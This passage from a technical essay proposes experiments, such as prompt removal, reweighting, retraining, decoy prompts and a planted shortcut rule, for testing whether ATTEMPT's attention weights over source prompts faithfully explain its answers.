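Even so, the weights in the forecasting model depend on which variables are being predicted, which ones have been measured and how long ago, but not on the measured values. Two patients whose blood was tested at the same times get identical weights, even if one has a normal potassium level and the other a dangerously high one. The model also adds each variable's most recent value directly to its forecast, outside the attention. A heart-rate forecast therefore starts from the last heart rate in full, however small its attention weight, much as ATTEMPT's blend always includes the target prompt.

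## Experiments that would settle the question

ATTEMPT's prompts are public and its language model is small, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could compare its attention weights with the effects of removing prompts. Asai and colleagues ran all their experiments on single cards with 24 GB of memory. The table lists four tests, from least to most demanding, and marks the new proposals.

| Test | What it takes | Origin |
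|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace a source prompt | Running the finished system up to 64 times per input | Adapted from tests on words and audio layers |
| Change the weights | Running the finished system, then training a second attention module | Adapted from tests on words; fixing the target prompt is new |
| Add decoys and plant a known cause | Training extra source prompts and new blends | New |
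| Retrain without a source task | About 35 training runs per target task | Leave-one-out retraining; closing the hidden routes is new |

### Removing one source prompt

Take a restaurant review and record the probability of ATTEMPT's answer. Then take one source prompt out of the blend, run T5 again and calculate

effect of prompt j = log p(answer, full blend) − log p(answer, blend without j).

With natural logarithms, an effect of 0.40 means the answer's probability fell by about a third, for example from 0.90 to 0.60. A negative effect means the prompt had been making the answer less likely.

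There are several ways to remove a prompt. Suppose the weights are 0.67 for SST-2, 0.24 for QQP and 0.09 for the Yelp target prompt. The target prompt then has a coefficient of 1.09.

| Treatment of the SST-2 prompt | SST-2 | QQP | Yelp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| Removed, other weights unchanged | 0 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| Removed, other weights rescaled | 0 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 2.00 |
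| Replaced by another block of equal size | 0.67 of the new block | 0.24 | 1.09 | 2.00 |

Removing the SST-2 prompt without rescaling leaves coefficients whose sum is a third lower than in any blend from training. Rescaling restores the total but triples the weight on the QQP prompt, so a changed answer might be due to the extra QQP. Replacing the SST-2 prompt avoids both problems, but the replacement may itself affect the answer. It makes sense to try both the average of the other source prompts and a block of random numbers, each scaled to the size of the SST-2 prompt. If all the methods rank the source prompts in the same order, the choice of method hardly matters.

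The experiment needs a control because removing a prompt with a large weight changes the blend more than removing one with a small weight. Joshi and Hauskrecht included a control in their erasure test. Masking the three variables with the largest weights raised their model's squared error by 0.0417, while masking the three with the smallest weights changed it by about 0.00001. This test is easy to pass because a variable with almost no weight adds almost nothing to the blend. For prompts, a harder control is to subtract a random block as large as the weighted SST-2 prompt. If that changes the answer just as much, the effect of removing the SST-2 prompt probably has nothing to do with film reviews.

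An experimenter should remove all six source prompts at once before ranking them. If the answer's probability barely changes, the prompts together hardly mattered for that review, and any ranking of them would be mostly noise.

Shapley values give credit even to prompts that can replace each other. Computing them exactly takes 64 runs of T5-base per review, one for each subset of the source prompts, or 64,000 runs for 1,000 reviews. The target prompt should stay in every blend, because removing it would take the system much further from the conditions it was trained under.

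### Why four prompts prove nothing

When the target task comes from GLUE, Asai and colleagues leave out the SQuAD and ReCoRD prompts, so only four source prompts remain. Suppose such a system gives one input the following weights, rescaled to add up to one, and removing the prompts has the following effects:

| Source prompt | Weight | Rank by weight | Effect | Rank by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
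| MNLI | 0.50 | 1 | 0.02 | 3 |
| QNLI | 0.25 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| QQP | 0.15 | 3 | 0.10 | 2 |
| SST-2 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.01 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a prompt's two ranks and n is the number of prompts. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

A correlation of 0.4 may suggest too much agreement here, since the prompt with half the weight had almost no effect. It is also weak evidence of any agreement, because a random ranking of four prompts would do at least this well 37.5% of the time (9 of 24 possible orders). Even a perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 tries. Six prompts are better, since only 21 of their 720 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.83.

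Averaging the correlation over 1,000 reviews reduces the noise from individual reviews, but it doesn't provide 1,000 independent tests, because all the reviews share the same prompts and attention module. If MNLI has the largest weight and QNLI has the largest effect on every review, the 1,000 correlations will be almost identical.

Independent evidence requires systems trained from different random seeds, each with new source prompts, because a prompt labeled "SST-2" comes from just one training run. If weights and effects were unrelated, the correlation across four prompts would have a standard deviation of 0.58, and the average correlation over ten such systems would have a standard deviation of 0.18. An average of 0.4 would therefore be hard to explain by chance, although the agreement between weights and effects would still be loose.

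Won resampled the test recordings 2,000 times and found that removing the hand-designed branch raised the error rate on replays by 0.53 to 1.07 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The same calculation would work for reviews, though it can't replace retraining.

The strong claim also implies that a source prompt has a larger effect on the inputs where it has more weight. An experiment could test this by correlating weight with effect across reviews, separately for each source prompt. As a control, it could pair each review's weights with the effects measured on a different review of the same task. If the weights rank the prompts by effect just as well in the mismatched pairs, they contain information about the task but not about individual decisions.

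### Removing prompts and keeping only a few

Removing one prompt shows whether the answer needed it, but not whether it would have been enough without the other source prompts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets, measure both for the words that an explanation picks out:

- Comprehensiveness is the probability of the answer for the full text minus its probability without the chosen words. A high score means that the answer depended on those words.
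- Sufficiency is the probability for the full text minus the probability with only the chosen words. A low score means that those words were enough.

For ATTEMPT, the chosen items would be the source prompts with the largest weights, and the target prompt would stay in both blends. If prompts A and B are interchangeable, removing A changes nothing, and neither does keeping A without B. Both scores are then zero, and together they show that A was enough but not necessary.

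These scores need a random baseline. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by attention, with LIME (a method that fits a simple formula to a model's answers on altered inputs), and at random. They removed the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. The table shows comprehensiveness on four of the datasets.

| Ranking | Film reviews | FEVER (fact checking) | MultiRC (reading) | e-SNLI (entailment) |
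|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.105 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention was clearly better than chance on film reviews but only slightly better on the other three datasets. Repetition in the texts can't fully explain attention's low scores, because LIME identified words in the same texts whose removal had much larger effects. With six source prompts, the random baseline needs no extra runs, because the 64 subsets already include every blend that any order of removal would produce.

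### Blends the model has never met

The main objection to these tests is that an answer might change only because ATTEMPT never trained on a blend without one of its source prompts.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show how large this problem can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained an image classifier that got 76.68% of test images right. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new classifiers on images with the same share of pixels replaced, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held enough information for a good classifier, so most of the original drop occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the first classifier.

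"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" recommends a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The pixels that an explanation ranks highest are removed from both the training and the test images, and a new model is trained and its accuracy measured. If the explanation is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are removed. The paper tests ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that puts all the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

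ROAR solves the problem, but the retrained model isn't the one being explained. It may have learned to use features that the first model ignored. If ROAR were applied to source prompts, it would come close to measuring the training effect, whereas the removal test is meant to measure the prompt effect.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) points out that ROAR can also leak information. The pattern of missing pixels depends on the explanation and may reveal the type of object, so a retrained model can learn from the pattern itself. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to blurriness in ROAR's scores and recommends using them more cautiously.

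#### Whether unfamiliarity matters

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual form of the objection is too weak. For a single trained model, the cause of the change is not in doubt, because the experimenter replaced part of the input and the output changed. On this view, if removing the SST-2 prompt flips a label, that label depended on the prompt in that system.

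Suppose someone trains a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank. The model was never trained on a blank, so its output for one depends largely on accidents such as its random starting point. These accidents affect every importance score. People expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from its data, so the scores mislead them even though each measurement is correct.

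This seems right, and it applies to ATTEMPT. A removal can have a real effect, but the size of that effect may mostly reflect how T5 happens to respond to an unusual block of numbers, in which case it would reveal little about film reviews.

#### Training with random removals

Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random, so the model learns to handle incomplete inputs before anyone tests an explanation. Accuracy on complete inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Madsen and colleagues hide words in Steerling-8B's training text for the same reason.

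Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune a copy of the finished model on inputs with random parts removed. During the test, they never remove a larger share of the input than they removed in training. Because the training removals are random, the copy can't learn from which parts an explanation selects. But the copy's parameters differ from the original's, so its results are only indirect evidence about the original model.

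A new version for ATTEMPT would train the target prompt and attention module on every example twice, once with the full blend and once with a random set of source prompts missing. This requires one extra training run per system. It also trains the target prompt to work when source prompts are missing, which could shrink the effects the experiment is meant to measure. The experimenter should therefore run the removal test on both the ordinary and the retrained systems. If the source prompts have the same order of importance in both, unfamiliar blends probably don't explain that order.

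Another check takes less compute because it needs no training. Suppose the weight on the SST-2 prompt ranges from 0.35 to 0.95 across Yelp reviews. On a review where it is 0.67, we could lower it to 0.35 and divide the difference among the other prompts, which keeps the SST-2 weight within its observed range. The combination of weights may still be unusual, but this is a much milder change than setting one to zero.

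### Changing the weights

A second group of tests keeps every prompt and changes only the proportions. For each input, replace the module's weights with one of the following and run T5 again:

- Equal weights on all the source prompts.
- The average weights for the target task.
- The module's own weights, shuffled among the source prompts.
- The weights that the module gave to another input from the same task.

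The target prompt's weight should stay as it was in the first three versions, so that only the division among source prompts changes. The experimenter should measure the change in the answer's log-probability, the share of labels that flip and, for comparison, how often two ordinary training runs give different labels.

If the task's average weights produce nearly the same answers as the weights the module computes for each input, the differences between inputs don't matter much. A heat map with one column per task might still be informative, but the weights for a single review would add nothing to it. If shuffling the weights doesn't change the answers either, how they are divided among the source prompts isn't important.

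Of these tests, using the attention weights from another input is the least open to the objection that the weights are unfamiliar to the model, because the attention module produced that exact set for a text of the same kind. If the answer doesn't change, the two sets of weights may simply have been nearly equal, so the results should include the distance between them. Nearly equal weights are a real possibility in ATTEMPT because its default temperature is high.

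#### A second attention module

The more demanding test is to train a second module that gives the same answers with different weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for words. For each input, let p₁ and p₂ be the answer probabilities from the two systems, and a₁ and a₂ their prompt weights. Training the second module minimizes the average of

D(p₁, p₂) − λ · JSD(a₁, a₂).

D measures how much the answers differ. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights, and the constant λ sets how strongly training pushes those weights apart. The second system counts as a success only if its accuracy is within the range of ordinary training runs. Those runs also show how much the weights vary by chance.

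The experimenter should do this twice, once with a trainable target prompt and once with a fixed one. If the target prompt can change, it can compensate for a constant shift in the weights, so the second module might succeed without changing the blend. If the target prompt is fixed, different weights almost always produce a different blend, so success would show that T5 gives the same answers to different blends.

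Even if the second module succeeds, the first set of weights could still be right, because each set might correctly describe its own system. Repeating the removal test on both systems would help decide whether both do. If the QQP prompt has both the larger weight and the larger effect in the second system, that system's weights pass the test too. If the SST-2 prompt still has the larger effect, the second set of weights is misleading, and ordinary accuracy could not have revealed this.

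### Decoys and a planted cause

The new designs in this group create cases in which the experimenter knows in advance which source task drove an answer, because nobody knows this for real tasks.

#### A duplicate and a block of noise

One experiment would add an exact copy of the SST-2 prompt to the candidates. In the running example, the original and the copy each get an attention weight of 0.40, so the total weight on SST-2 rises from 0.67 to 0.80 even though the copy contains no new information.

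The next step is to retrain the attention module and target prompt with the duplicate in place. If the total weight returns to about 0.67, training has corrected for the duplicate. If it stays higher, the weights partly reflect how many similar prompts the designer included. That would matter for ATTEMPT's real sources, because QNLI was adapted from SQuAD.

A second decoy is a prompt of random numbers with the same size as a real one. It can't carry knowledge from a task, so a large weight on it would be a reason to doubt every other weight. Measuring how the output changes when this decoy is removed is just as useful.

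Suppose the noise prompt N always gets a weight of 0.20. During training, the target prompt can learn to contribute −0.20N to the blend, which cancels the noise. Removing the noise prompt after training leaves −0.20N behind, which may change the answer. The noise would then have a prompt effect even though the system learned nothing from it. A real source prompt's task should therefore get credit only if the prompt has a clearly larger effect than noise of the same weight and size.

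#### A rule that only one source task teaches

The planted cause is a simple rule that the model can learn from only one place:

1. Split the SST-2 training reviews at random into halves A and B. In half A, add the word "Tuesday" to some reviews and label all of those negative. Add it to half B equally often, without changing the labels.
2. Train one source prompt on each half. Check that the model follows the rule with prompt A alone but not with prompt B alone.
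3. Train the attention module and the Yelp target prompt on reviews that never mention Tuesday. Start the target prompt from random word vectors, and skip the module's earlier training on source tasks.
4. Add "on Tuesday" to favourable Yelp reviews and count how many answers turn negative.
5. Repeat everything with the rule in half B.

If the answers turn negative in both systems, but not in a third system trained without the rule, the rule caused the change. The change can only have come from prompt A in the first system and prompt B in the second. Faithful weights should be higher for A on those reviews in the first system and higher for B in the second. Removing the prompt with the rule should also turn the answers positive again.

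The attention module may well fail this test, because it isn't trained to respond to "Tuesday". The test is still fair, since the strong claim covers every input and an unexpected shortcut is exactly the kind of cause a user would want an explanation to reveal. If blending removes the rule and the answers stay positive, the test provides no evidence about the weights.

Ideally, the language model should not have been trained on any of the labelled tasks. T5 v1.1 meets this condition. Asai and colleagues had trouble training prompts on an adapted version of it, but the check in step 2 would reveal any such problem early. The original T5 is an acceptable substitute because it wasn't trained on the Tuesday rule.

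An experimenter can also use the planted case to check the test itself. Zheng and colleagues damage a good explanation by known amounts and check whether a measure of faithfulness ranks the damaged versions correctly. In their experiments, the ordinary removal measure sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the truth. For ATTEMPT, the experimenter could start with weights that match the known causes and shuffle more of them at each step. If the average rank correlation doesn't fall as the damage increases, a high correlation isn't evidence that the real weights are faithful.

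### Retraining without a source task

Only retraining can show what ATTEMPT would have output if it had been trained without SST-2. The experimenter trains the system with all six source tasks, retrains it with each task left out in turn, and compares the results on the same reviews.

The attention module's earlier training must also leave out the removed task, since the task could otherwise still influence the output. The other five source prompts can stay as they are because they come from separate training runs.

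Removing MNLI would also change the target prompt's usual starting point, so all runs should initialize the target prompt in the same way. Random word vectors are the simplest choice, but they worked badly for PAWS with ordinary prompt tuning. A prompt trained on a seventh dataset, unrelated to the six sources, would probably be more stable. Replacing the removed source prompt with a noise prompt would keep the number of candidates the same.

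For Yelp, neither SQuAD nor ReCoRD is used in the module's earlier training or in the target prompt's starting point, so within ATTEMPT they can directly affect the answer only through their own prompts. If the prompt effect and the training effect still differ for these two tasks, the difference must come from how the rest of the system adapts. QNLI shares its material with SQuAD, so one set of runs should leave out both.

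Hooker and colleagues repeated each training condition five times. Running seven conditions with five random seeds each would take 35 runs. Asai and colleagues report that their training runs finished within 24 hours, so one card would need at most about five weeks per target task, plus the time to train the module beforehand. Testing all 64 combinations the same way would take 320 runs. Zhang and colleagues' surrogate models could reduce that number by predicting some of the results.

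The measure is the change in each answer's log-probability, averaged over the five seeds. Repeated runs with all six tasks show how large a change can arise by chance. If a prompt has a large prompt effect but its task has a small training effect, the finished system relied on the prompt but could have learned to give the answer without it. If the prompt effect is small and the training effect is large, the task influenced the answer other than through its prompt, and a small weight on that prompt would understate the task's importance.

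A claim about the task's whole influence would also require a language model that hadn't already trained on SST-2, as the original T5 had.

### Matching results to claims

The weak claim needs a separate check because none of these four tests measures similarity between tasks. Before looking at the weights, the experimenter should rank the source tasks by their similarity to each target. Similarity could be measured by how well each source prompt works as the starting point for the target prompt in ordinary prompt tuning, without the attention module. If the weak claim is true, this ranking should match the average weights across many target tasks.

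The experimenter should also decide in advance how close a match has to be. In the table, "yes" means that the pattern supports the claim for the experiment's target tasks, and "no" means that it counts against the claim for those tasks.

| Pattern of results | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| Larger weights go with larger removal effects on most inputs and across seeds, the effects exceed those of random blocks, and the weights follow the planted rule | Yes, for the effects of prompts | Depends on the similarity ranking |
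| The same, and retraining without each task gives effects in the same order | Yes, for the effects of training tasks too | Depends on the similarity ranking |
| Average weights match average removal effects, but the weights for each input do no better than the task's average | No, though they may show which prompts matter on average | Depends on the similarity ranking |
| Average weights match the similarity ranking but not the removal effects | No | Yes |
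| Removing all the source prompts hardly changes the answers, and average weights match the similarity ranking | No | Yes |
| A second module gives the same answers with very different weights, and removal effects don't follow its weights | No, as a general claim about the design | Yes, if ordinary training runs still match the similarity ranking |
| The order of the weights changes from seed to seed and matches neither the removal effects nor the similarity ranking | No | No |
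| A noise prompt regularly gets more weight than closely related tasks, with little effect when removed | No | No |
| The order of the removal effects depends on the method of removal | Undecided | Depends on the similarity ranking |
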